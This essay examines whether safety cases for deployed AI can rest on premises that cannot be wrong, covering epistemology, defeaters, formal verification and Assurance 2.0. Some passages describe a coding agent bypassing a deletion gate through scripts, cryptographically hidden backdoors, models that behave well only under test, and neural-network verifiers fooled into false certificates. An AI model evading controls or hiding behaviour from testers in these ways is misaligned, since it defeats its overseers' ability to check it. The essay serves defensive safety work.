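# Whether Safety Arguments for Deployed AI Systems Can Rest on Claims That Cannot Be Wrong

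## Incorrigible claims and the premises of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants since the 1960s, later for oil platforms and railways, and AI developers have lately begun to write them for AI models. Like any argument, a safety case starts from premises for which it offers no further argument. Philosophers call such premises foundational, and they have long disagreed about how certain a foundation has to be. An incorrigible claim, in the philosophers' sense, is a claim that no later evidence could show to be mistaken. Two questions follow for AI: whether any claim about a system's behaviour or internals could be incorrigible, and whether a safety argument needs one that is. (AI safety researchers also call a system "corrigible" when it lets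 its operators correct it or shut it down. That is a property of machines, not of claims, and a different matter.)

### The regress of reasons

Suppose a woman predicts that Fred will die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, but admits to a friend that the cancer is only a hunch. Her prediction is then unjustified, because her belief about the cancer is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* draws from cases like this the rule that to be justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be justified in believing E. A second, more disputed clause adds that she must also be justified in believing that E makes P probable. Under this clause, a palm reader who is right that Fred's "lifeline" is short still isn't justified in predicting his death from it, because she has no good reason to believe that a short lifeline makes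 an early death probable.

The first clause alone starts a regress. P rests on E1, E1 on E2, and E2 on E3, and the rule sets no stopping point. The second clause adds more regresses, because the link between E1 and P also needs a reason, that reason needs another, and the same is true of each new link. Critics of the second clause reply that it confuses having a justified belief with being able to show that one has it. This reply has some force for private belief, but much less for a safety case, which exists to show other people that a belief is justified. Its writers therefore have to defend the links as well as the evidence.

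Such a chain can go three ways. It may stop at a belief that needs no support from other beliefs, as foundationalists hold. It may circle back, so that P is among its own supports. Critics object that the circle adds nothing if P is already justified, and that P has no justification to pass on if it isn't. Coherentists reply that a belief is justified by fitting into a whole web of beliefs, rather than by a line of support. Or the chain may never end. People cannot complete an infinite chain of reasoning, but infinitists such as the philosopher Peter Klein think they don't have to, as long as a new reason is available for each belief. Sceptics reject all three options and conclude that no belief is justified, which would include belief in their own conclusion.

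Foundationalism comes in stronger and weaker forms. In the strong form, which most readers associate with Descartes, the basic beliefs are certain. This is attractive because valid deductions from true beliefs can only lead to true conclusions. Anyone who believes that she exists is right, and so is anyone who believes that she has at least one belief, but there are few other examples of such certainty. A. J. Ayer's explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is that when a belief and the fact it concerns are separate states of affairs, there is no contradiction in supposing the first without the second. An engineer's belief about an AI model is separate from the model's behaviour in this way, so it could be wrong.

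In the modest form of foundationalism, basic beliefs have some justification that does not come from other beliefs, but they can be wrong. A man who sees a table in front of him can reasonably believe that there is a table until he has evidence against it. There are enough beliefs of this kind to support others, but if one is mistaken, valid deduction from it will not remove the mistake.

### Four words for certainty

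The terms "incorrigible", "infallible", "indubitable" and "indefeasible" are easy to confuse, partly because philosophers have used them loosely and partly because a few favourite examples seem to fit all four.

A claim is incorrigible if no later evidence could show it to be wrong. The traditional example is a sufferer's claim "I have a headache", which no brain scan is supposed to be able to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) instead uses "incorrigible" for a belief that its holder is incapable of giving up. Its example is a mother who is tortured by doubt but cannot stop believing that her son is innocent of a murder. Her belief is not incorrigible in the sense that matters for safety arguments, because evidence could show that her son did it.

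A belief is infallible when its grounds rule out its being false, as with a person's belief that she exists. This definition needs care with mathematics. A true theorem could not have been false, so someone who guesses it correctly on worthless grounds also holds a belief that could not have been false. One repair is to measure the grounds by probability, so that a belief p is certain on grounds j when the probability of p given j is 1. But j can pass on a probability of 1 to p only if j itself has a probability of 1, and something must account for that in turn, so the regress returns.

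A belief is indubitable when its holder cannot doubt it, which is a fact about the holder's psychology. Wittgenstein thought that some beliefs, such as the belief that the earth existed long before one's own birth, must stand fast like hinges if doubt about anything else is to be possible. But a person can be unable to doubt something false. Any certainty comes from the holder's reasons, and without good reasons, his inability to doubt the belief is no evidence that it is true.

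A justification is indefeasible if no credible new information would overturn it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of a defeasible justification. Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts, happens to look at one of the few real barns, and believes that he sees a barn. He is right, and he has good reasons, but a single true report about the town would undermine them. If he stops the car, walks round the building and goes inside, the report no longer undermines his justification, which is now indefeasible for any ordinary purpose. It is still not infallible, since a sufficiently vivid dream could have given him the same experiences.

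Certainty can also lapse over time. Descartes allowed that an atheist could be certain of a theorem while attending to it, but held that he could lose that certainty later, when he wondered whether his mind was trustworthy at all. Similarly, a premise that is beyond doubt only on the day a company releases an AI system covers only that day, even if the company runs the system for a year.

It is easy to see why people would want such premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on certainty, a reasoner whose premises have a probability of 1 need not track how small risks of error add up, and one whose premises are indefeasible may dismiss contrary evidence as misleading. The second permission is dangerous for a safety team, because a team that holds a false premise to be beyond correction will treat any alarm that contradicts the premise as faulty and leave the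 system running.

### Claims, argument and evidence

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after their own disasters in the late 1980s. The idea was that regulators should set goals and operators, who know their plants, should argue that they meet them. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, took up the method much later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt the method because it looks sensible,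 not because there is conclusive evidence that it works.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. Claims are statements that can be true or false, and the whole case exists to support a top claim. Evidence is data, such as test results, logs and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and writers tend to leave it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. The omission matters because data cannot serve as a premise on its own. A log file is neither true nor false, so the premise has to be a claim about the log, such as that it records every command the system ran.

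Take a company that deploys a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. The top claim of its safety case is that *it will not delete production data without authorisation*, production data being the live records on which the business depends. The company has three pieces of evidence:

- a check that the weights of the deployed model, the learned numbers that determine its responses, match the weights of the model that the testers examined;
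- the logs of 10,000 test tasks, which show no failure;
- a review of the agent's permissions, that is, of what its accounts allow it to read, change and delete.

The argument might run as follows. The agent completed 10,000 tasks without an unauthorised deletion, so it is not disposed to make one. The deployed model is the one that completed those tasks, so the finding applies to it. If the agent does attempt an unauthorised deletion, its accounts lack the rights to carry it out.

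The regress appears in this argument almost at once, most obviously in the evidence. A reviewer may ask why anyone should trust the logs. If the company replies that the logging software captures every command, the reviewer can ask how it knows that. The regress also appears in the stated assumptions, such as that no employee will lend the agent an administrator's password, which the company writes down without testing. It is easier to miss in the description of the setting. The top claim uses the term "authorisation", which has meaning only relative to a description of who may authorise what. If a manager types "clear out the old tables", the case relies on some answer to whether he has authorised a deletion, and the company may never have argued for that answer.

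Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, make these stopping points unusually visible. In their method, the claims of a safety case form a tree, and the accompanying software starts from the leaves to work out which claims have support. It counts an assumption as true once someone has designated it as an assumption and justified the choice. It counts a known doubt as false once someone has accepted it as a residual risk, too small to matter. Where a branch leads to a separate case, the software uses the verdict that case has already received. At the lowest level, it checks only that each item of evidence is present, and people must judge the item's merit further up the tree.

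A written safety case has a foundationalist structure, whatever its authors think about epistemology, because its argument is a tree with no circles and the document someone signs must be finite. A coherentist could still point out that the three pieces of evidence about the coding agent are stronger because they agree, and an infinitist could say that the company should have another reason ready for the next reviewer. Even so, the argument stops somewhere on the day of the decision. This structure does not settle whether the foundations must be certain, as in strong foundationalism, or only justified, as in modest foundationalism.

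### Three ways to defeat an argument

A defeater is a claim that, if believed, would remove the justification for another claim. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a belief is false. Mary has one when she sees what looks like a sheep in a field and the owner tells her that there are no sheep in it. An *undercutting* defeater removes the reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. A visitor to a factory has one when he sees widgets that look red and the superintendent tells him that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

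Safety engineers add a third kind of defeater, the *undermining* defeater, which attacks a premise. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) illustrates all three kinds with the inference that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The objection that Tweety is a penguin rebuts the conclusion, while the objection that Tweety is a juvenile undercuts the inference, because a young bird is still a bird but may not fly yet. The objection that Tweety is a bat undermines the premise. Undermining defeaters attack the belief in E and undercutting defeaters attack the belief that E makes P probable, so they correspond to the two clauses of the rule that began the regress.

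The argument about the coding agent is open to all three kinds of defeater. If a database record shows that the agent erased a customer table last Tuesday without approval, the top claim has a rebutting defeater and is false. If the logging software dropped every command that ran for more than a minute, the claim that 10,000 tasks passed without failure has an undermining defeater. If the testers used only small throwaway databases, there is an undercutting defeater, because the logs may be accurate yet give little reason to expect the same conduct with live records. Undercutting defeaters are perhaps the easiest to overlook, because the evidence itself can still be accurate. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) gives the example of a program that checks software for coding errors. The program may find every error it can detect and still miss timing faults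 or specification mistakes that no such program can detect.

Goodenough and colleagues searched for defeaters of a small claim, that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. An expert review had found no ambiguity, and the logs showed no user errors. They raised six doubts about this evidence: the experts might have reviewed an outdated design, the review might have been poor, the logs might be inaccurate, the trials might have been too few, the users might have been atypical, and the conditions of use might have been atypical. They treated the first four as answered and left the last two open. They answered the doubt about the quality of the review by claiming that the reviewers had followed accepted practice, but gave no further support for that claim. They admit that doubts can in principle continue forever, though in practice people stop when no further doubt seems credible.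 This is modest foundationalism, with the engineers' judgement deciding where the foundation lies.

### Which premise could be fixed?

Much of the keypad list also applies to the coding agent. Even the match between the weights, which looks like the strongest of its three supports, could be mistaken. Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of each of the two files, and if the fingerprints agree, the files are almost certainly the same. But an engineer may have fingerprinted the copy on disk while the server was running a different one. The agent could also differ from the one tested despite having the same weights, if the company has changed the model's instructions or tools since.

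Only the 10,000 tasks bear directly on how the agent behaves, but they also depend on the most assumptions, from the accuracy of the logs to the resemblance between test tasks and real ones. The permissions review requires no assumptions about what the agent is disposed to do, since an account without the right to delete cannot delete. But administrators grant new permissions every week, so a review from Monday may be out of date by Friday. The review also doesn't cover scripts, where an agent that writes software can put a deletion that an employee with wider permissions later runs.

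A sensible reviewer could therefore raise some doubt about each of the three. Whether that doubt disqualifies a premise depends on the standard premises have to meet, and there are four main views of that standard. The first is that mathematical proof can supply fixed premises, chiefly through formal verification, which proves that a model of a system meets a written specification. The indefeasibility view, which Bloomfield and colleagues hold, allows premises to be fallible but requires that no credible new information would overturn their justification. Fallibilists, including Kaas and Habli (2024) in *Assuring AI safety*, hold that every premise stays open to revision but that a safety claim can still count as knowledge. On the probabilistic view, each premise carries a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and these credences determine how much confidence the top claim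 deserves.

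## The view that mathematical proof can supply fixed premises

The best examples of claims that no later evidence will overturn come from mathematics, such as Euclid's theorem, proved about 2,300 years ago, that there is no largest prime number. The premises about the coding agent, by contrast, were all open to some doubt. If the company could prove that the agent will not delete production data without authorisation, its safety case could start from a theorem, and a reviewer who disputed the theorem would have to find a mistake in the proof.

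### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the most ambitious plan of this kind. They define a guaranteed safe system as one with three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally the certificate is a proof that covers all inputs. Where nobody can find such a proof, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing power.

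For the coding agent, the world model would describe the database, the accounts and the effect of each command. The guarantee applies to the agent together with the software and hardware around it, so it may not require proving anything about the neural network. The company might place a small program, a gate, between the agent and the database. The gate would pass on a deletion only if an authorised person had approved it. An engineer then proves that no unauthorised deletion has taken place at the start, and that if none has taken place before the gate handles a command, none has taken place afterwards, whatever the command is. By induction, none ever takes place, even if the agent spends years trying to get round the gate.

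This proof covers every command because the engineer works out what the gate does with a command *c* while assuming nothing about *c*. A tester has to choose particular commands to run, and learns directly only about those.

Dalrymple and colleagues object to relying on tests for several reasons. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. An attacker can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret input sets off, and use cryptography to make it very hard to find. Even a long record without failures is evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues would conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (This is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles still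 has a 37% chance of driving a million without one.) But that conclusion would no longer hold if other drivers learned to bully self-driving cars. Testing also cannot easily rule out that a model recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

Some supporters of this view compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory more than proof, because engineers with a better theory still had no proof that a given bridge would stand.

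### How far proof reaches in 2026

Until recently, the main practical objection to formal verification was the amount of work it required. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processes), took about 20 person-years. AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

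The proofs grew out of fuzz tests. A fuzzer throws huge numbers of generated inputs at a program in the hope of crashing it, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and hands it to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each of the 239 entry points has a theorem of the following form:

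*For every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program, running on that input in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

*Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, describes a bug that Claude found in an image decoder. The bug did no harm unless the decoder was given an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Testing cannot try every input up to that size. The number of inputs shorter than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, while the number that a fuzzer would have tried at a million a second since the Big Bang has 24. Claude corrected bugs like this one and then wrote proofs for the repaired code.

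The proofs run to about 180 million lines. No human will read them, and nobody needs to, because a separate program called Rocq checked every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that nonsense in an AI model's proof doesn't matter, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker could have a bug, but only a small part of it has to be right. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have also written the core of Lean, another proof checker, in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and published it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day, Lean's developers had run it through the checker and confirmed it. A theorem checked this way is a strong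 candidate for a claim that cannot be wrong.

Other teams have proved theorems about code for more widely used processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two firms believe is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a whole Linux process on x86, the processor family in most servers. A team at Google DeepMind proved that the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, compiled for Arm processors, matches its specification. Tom's Hardware, in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, reports that the work comprises 1.2 million lines of Lean for the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million for the machine instructions. Both teams worked on the binary, the file that the processor executes, instead of the source code that programmers write. As Leip explains, this means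 people don't have to trust the compiler, since a compiler bug cannot invalidate a proof about the compiler's output.

The company with the coding agent could use FlashProve, a prototype described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply, which addresses the doubt about whether the server is running the weights that the engineer fingerprinted. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) took about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model. Because of this overhead, the company might prove only a sample of the agent's replies. The proofs would establish which model wrote those replies,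 but not whether that model is safe. Anthropic also declines to guarantee that the published paper, the protocol it verified in Lean and the code that runs all match.

### Fetzer's objection

In the late 1980s, there was a bitter dispute about the gap between what has been proved about a program and what a machine does. In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can verify a running program by mathematics, even in principle. He pointed out that "program" can mean either an abstract object, like an equation, or a physical pattern in a computer's memory that causes the computer to do things. A proof about a program needs premises about the effect of each instruction. These premises are true by definition for an abstract machine, but for a physical machine they are claims about circuits, which only observation can support. Proof therefore gives certainty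 about the abstract object and, at best, well-supported expectations about the physical computer.

*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) recounts the furious replies, in which some correspondents accused Fetzer of knowing nothing about the field and others accused the editor of publishing something dangerous. The best-known letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), was signed by ten computer scientists. It complained that Fetzer had invented the goal he attacked, since verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. That may well be a fair defence of their profession, but it concedes Fetzer's point that a proof cannot make a claim about a deployed system incorrigible.

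Others have tried to show that the argument itself fails. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, observes that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a logical truth, which every program meets, then a one-line proof verifies any program, including one running on real hardware. The refutation works, but only with a specification that requires nothing. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a device, and thinks the supposed impossibility comes from confusing the two. He adds that even a program in his sense has a context of application, which people often leave unstated.

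Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies more broadly that Newton also proved theorems about abstract objects, and that his theorems were good enough to put people on the moon. He thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who believes that verification lets engineers give up testing. He prefers the computer scientist Avra Cohn's critique, published a year after Fetzer's, of particular exaggerations about what people had verified. But the historian of computing Edgar Daylight wrote, after reading the research overview of a large American verification project, that most researchers in verification had never taken Fetzer's simple objections seriously.

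Fetzer was right that verification cannot give certainty, but wrong to conclude that it is pointless. Paulson's comparison with a test drive shows why. An experienced motorist can drive a car for half an hour and judge how it will handle in snow. A computer is more like a car that drives well but explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Testers are unlikely to try 26 leaves, but a proof can cover every number. The real car may still differ from the one in the proof.

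### What the seL4 proof assumes

The developers of seL4 have been unusually frank about this worry. Their central theorem is that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. When they finished the proof in 2009, they published a list of what it took for granted:

- the compiler that turns the C code into machine code;
- a few hundred lines of assembly code;
- the code that starts the machine up;
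- the management of the processor's caches;
- the hardware itself.

The kernel's developers later dealt with the compiler by proving, for some processors, that the machine code matches the C code. They still test the kernel. Gerwin Klein, one of the developers, told Paulson that they test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations outside the proof, and speed and timing. They even test verified functions, to confirm that the specification matches what people intended.

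Such systems have an encouraging record. When researchers looked for faults in CompCert, a verified C compiler, the bugs they found were in its unverified parts, and Paulson concludes that bugs do not turn up in verified code. A more recent case, described by the blogger kirancodes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, fits the pattern. Kirancodes fuzzed a version of the compression library zlib with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for files of up to 1 GB. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, a fault in which software writes outside the memory set aside for it. The bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends. The theorem was true, but users of the library would still have been exposed to the bug.

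### Real numbers and deployed neural networks

The same gap is wider for neural networks. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that no tiny change to a certain image will alter the class a network assigns to it. Researchers define a function *f* so that *f(x)* ≥ 0 exactly when the class stays the same. The verifier then has to prove that *f(x)* ≥ 0 for every *x* in a small neighbourhood of the image. The verifier is sound if every statement it reports as true is true.

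But *f* is a function of real numbers, and computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. With double precision and rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded to 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. A network adds up long lists of numbers, and parallel hardware may add them in a different order each time. The same input can therefore produce different outputs, none of which need equal *f(x)*.

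Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if it is right about *f*, and *practically sound* if it is right about every output that the deployed network could produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. They also tested several well-known, theoretically sound verifiers, which track the interval in which each number must lie or use symbolic refinements of that method. Every verifier they tested could be made to certify networks that broke the property once deployed.

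The researchers built these networks for the purpose, and an honest developer's network is unlikely to stray so far from its theoretical version. This is only modest reassurance, because a safety case has to allow for tampering. The problem can also arise without tampering, and Szász and colleagues cite other work in which reordering the operations was enough to produce misclassified inputs. They see a possible solution in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit. A theorem about the deployed network is therefore possible in principle, but engineers have to include the chip, the number format and the order of operations in the mathematics, and Szász and colleagues argue that this makes verification much harder to compute.

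### An incompleteness theorem

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that safety verification faces an obstacle in principle. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan encodes an interaction with an AI system (the input, the output and the policy) as one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. The theorem applies to any formal theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. When n is large enough, T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

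To prove this, suppose that T did prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. Someone could then write a program that searches the proofs in T until it finds one of "P(x) and K(x) > n" for some x, and prints that x. The program has to contain a description of T, whose length is fixed, and the number n, which takes only about log n bits. (A million takes 20 bits.) So when n is large, a program much shorter than n bits prints x. But T proves only truths, so no program that short can print x, which is a contradiction.

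This reasoning does not depend on the policy. If P(x) meant only "x is a string", the proof would work unchanged, and it would be the result about complexity that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant interactions above a given complexity. This follows only if certifying an interaction includes proving how complex it is, which no safety case requires. If the policy is that replies must be shorter than 100 words, for example, a verifier can certify every compliant reply by counting its words, however complicated the question was. Similarly, Anthropic's no-crash theorems cover every string shorter than 64 MB, and almost all of those strings are close to the maximum complexity for their length.

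Hasan's result also does not rule out attaching a separate proof of compliance to each output, which he recommends. His theorem about complexity is correct, but it has little bearing on whether engineers can prove that a particular system is safe.

### Proofs about a model's internals

The proof about the gate doesn't involve the neural network, but some safety claims have to, such as the claim that a model gets a certain kind of question right because of how it works inside. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove claims of this sort in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a network's weights carry out. The researchers trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read a few numbers and output the largest, and then proved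 lower bounds on how often the models were right.

The most obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. If each input is a sequence of four numbers, and each number has 64 possible values, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, and running them all gives the exact accuracy. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 tokens.

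A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. These models paid most attention to the largest number in the sequence and copied whatever they attended to. The prover can therefore group sequences, for example by their largest and last numbers, and work out the worst case for the other numbers in each group. If the model is right in the worst case, it is right on the whole group. Otherwise, the prover has to count the whole group as wrong, even though the model may answer most of its sequences correctly. Larger groups shorten the proof but usually loosen the bound. A proof might show that a model is right at least 80% of the time when it is actually right 99% of the time.

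Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of building such proofs, on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was the part of the weights that nobody could explain, which consists of small deviations that look like noise. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a short proof has to assume they all push towards the wrong answer, and the allowances for error compound from one step of the computation to the next.

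A later 2024 paper by Wilson Wu, Gross and two colleagues extended the method slightly, to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. The proofs took about a third as long as an exhaustive check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These are still toy models, and an average accuracy of 95% does not guarantee that any single answer is correct. Gross and Agrawal also co-wrote Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries, which are real software that people use every day. It is easier to prove things about such software than about a trained network, because programmers write software in parts that other people can understand and training does not structure a network that way.

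### A short list of assumptions

Supporters of verification generally accept that their guarantees are conditional. A proof establishes that if certain assumptions hold, the system meets its specification. The Substack writer astrangeattractor defends such guarantees in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, arguing that people always have to trust something and that a proof shortens the list of what they must trust. Once a program is verified, its next failure has to come from something on that list, whereas before it could have come from any line of the program.

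The lists of assumptions can be specific. The Ethereum Foundation, describing a project to verify part of a virtual machine, names the core of Lean, the extraction of the formal model from the code, and the translation of the official RISC-V specification. It also names less common assumptions, such as the correctness of the machinery connecting the components. Different people can check different items. Many items recur across projects, so when one team finds an error in a processor model, every other team that uses the model benefits. An assumption can also be proved later. In July 2025, a blockchain developer proved that, in a mathematical model of its system, every transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. Category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) reports that the developer later proved a link between the model and the actual code.

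This is a good reply when the list of assumptions is short. For the gate in front of the database, the company has to assume that the database carries out commands as its manual describes, that there is no other route to the data, that nobody has stolen the means of approving deletions, and that "approved" in the specification matches what the managers mean by it. A competent outsider could examine all of this in a few weeks, which is much better than having to assume that 10,000 test tasks resemble everything the agent will meet in use.

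The length of the list depends mostly on the specification. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a machine-checked proof, written by Claude, that used only three standard axioms. People could compare its one-line statement of the theorem with the version in Mathlib, the public library of Lean mathematics. "The program does not crash" is nearly as simple a specification, but most software should do more than not crash. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write down how an application should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it, and that designers cannot foresee everything its users will do.

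"The AI system does not cause harm" is far harder to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. Their definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. For a system that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to include those people. The assumption that such a model is accurate is only one item on the list, but nobody could check it in a few weeks. It is an empirical claim of exactly the kind Fetzer had in mind.

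This problem can arise even with the coding agent, because a script that it writes and an employee later runs does not go through the gate. The proof about the gate remains valid, but it does not protect against a deletion in the script unless the world model includes that employee.

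## The view that premises must be beyond credible doubt, though not infallible

The company failed to think of the script that bypasses the gate. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, and Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, have built a standard for safety cases around such oversights. In their method, called Assurance 2.0, they ask the people who write a safety case to look for objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

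### From knowledge to justified belief

Ideally, a company would know that its system is safe. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, begins with the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief and a case from Bertrand Russell that challenges it. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so few people would say that she knows the time. Edmund Gettier published two cases with the same pattern in 1963, and philosophers have tried to repair the analysis since.

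Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed one repair in 1969, and Peter Klein proposed a version in 1971. They required that the justification have no defeaters. Alice's justification has one, because she would no longer trust the clock if she learned that it had stopped.

This requirement is too strict. Suppose a witness sees a man who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a book from the library, and correctly concludes that Tom stole it. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother says that he is away on a trip and that his identical twin is in the library, but she has dementia and there is no twin. The mother's statement is a defeater, but her dementia defeats it. The theory therefore has to allow defeaters that are themselves defeated, and a critic can then ask what might defeat the second defeater, and so on.

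Rushby drops the philosophers' requirement that a belief must be true to count as knowledge, but keeps the requirement that it be justified. Only an omniscient being could check whether a belief is true without relying on reasons for it, and engineers have no use for badly justified beliefs that are true by luck. There must be no new information that would make people retract their belief in the case or, "more realistically", none that they can imagine.

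A belief that no true information would overturn must be true, because its falsehood would itself be information that overturned it. A claim that met this strict standard would be incorrigible, but no reviewer could establish that it did. Reviewers can establish that competent people searched for objections until they found no more, but a belief can pass that test and still be false.

### Steps that leave no gap

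Rushby divides the steps of a safety case into evidential steps, which go from evidence to a claim, and reasoning steps, which go from some claims to another claim. He wants all the uncertainty to be in the evidential steps, where people can weigh it, so he requires every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that if the claims it starts from are true, the claim it reaches must be true.

An aeroplane isn't safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, since the danger may lie in how they work together. But a system with three parts that run in turn, taking at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, will respond within 10 milliseconds if passing data between them takes no more than 1 millisecond in total.

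Suppose the company argues that its coding agent cannot delete production data because it cannot do so through the database's command line or web interface. These two claims suggest the conclusion but do not entail it. The company can make the argument deductive by adding a *side-claim* that there are no other routes to the data. A reviewer who remembers that scripts are another route can then identify the side-claim as false.

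In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby insist on deduction mainly because a step that merely suggests its conclusion leaves a doubt unspecified, and a side-claim makes that doubt explicit. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), allows non-deductive steps where they are strictly necessary, and suggests that software could mark an unfinished step in a draft with an unsupported side-claim that something is missing.

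This style of argument is known as natural language deductivism. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name as a criticism, because she thought treating everyday arguments as attempted proofs misrepresents them. Bloomfield and Rushby are happy to use the name, since a safety case is not an everyday argument. This style of argument differs from mathematical proof in that its premises need only be reasonable or plausible, so its conclusion is no better than reasonable or plausible.

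### Weighing the evidence

The premises come from the evidential steps. These steps cannot be deductive, because 10,000 clean test tasks do not entail that the agent has no disposition to delete data. The company has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

An obvious way is to ask how probable the claim is, given the evidence. But a company that was already confident in its agent would give a high answer even if the evidence were worthless. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, therefore use confirmation measures, which score how much the evidence contributes. One of them comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. For a claim C and evidence E, it compares the credence in C after seeing E with the credence before:

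*Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]*

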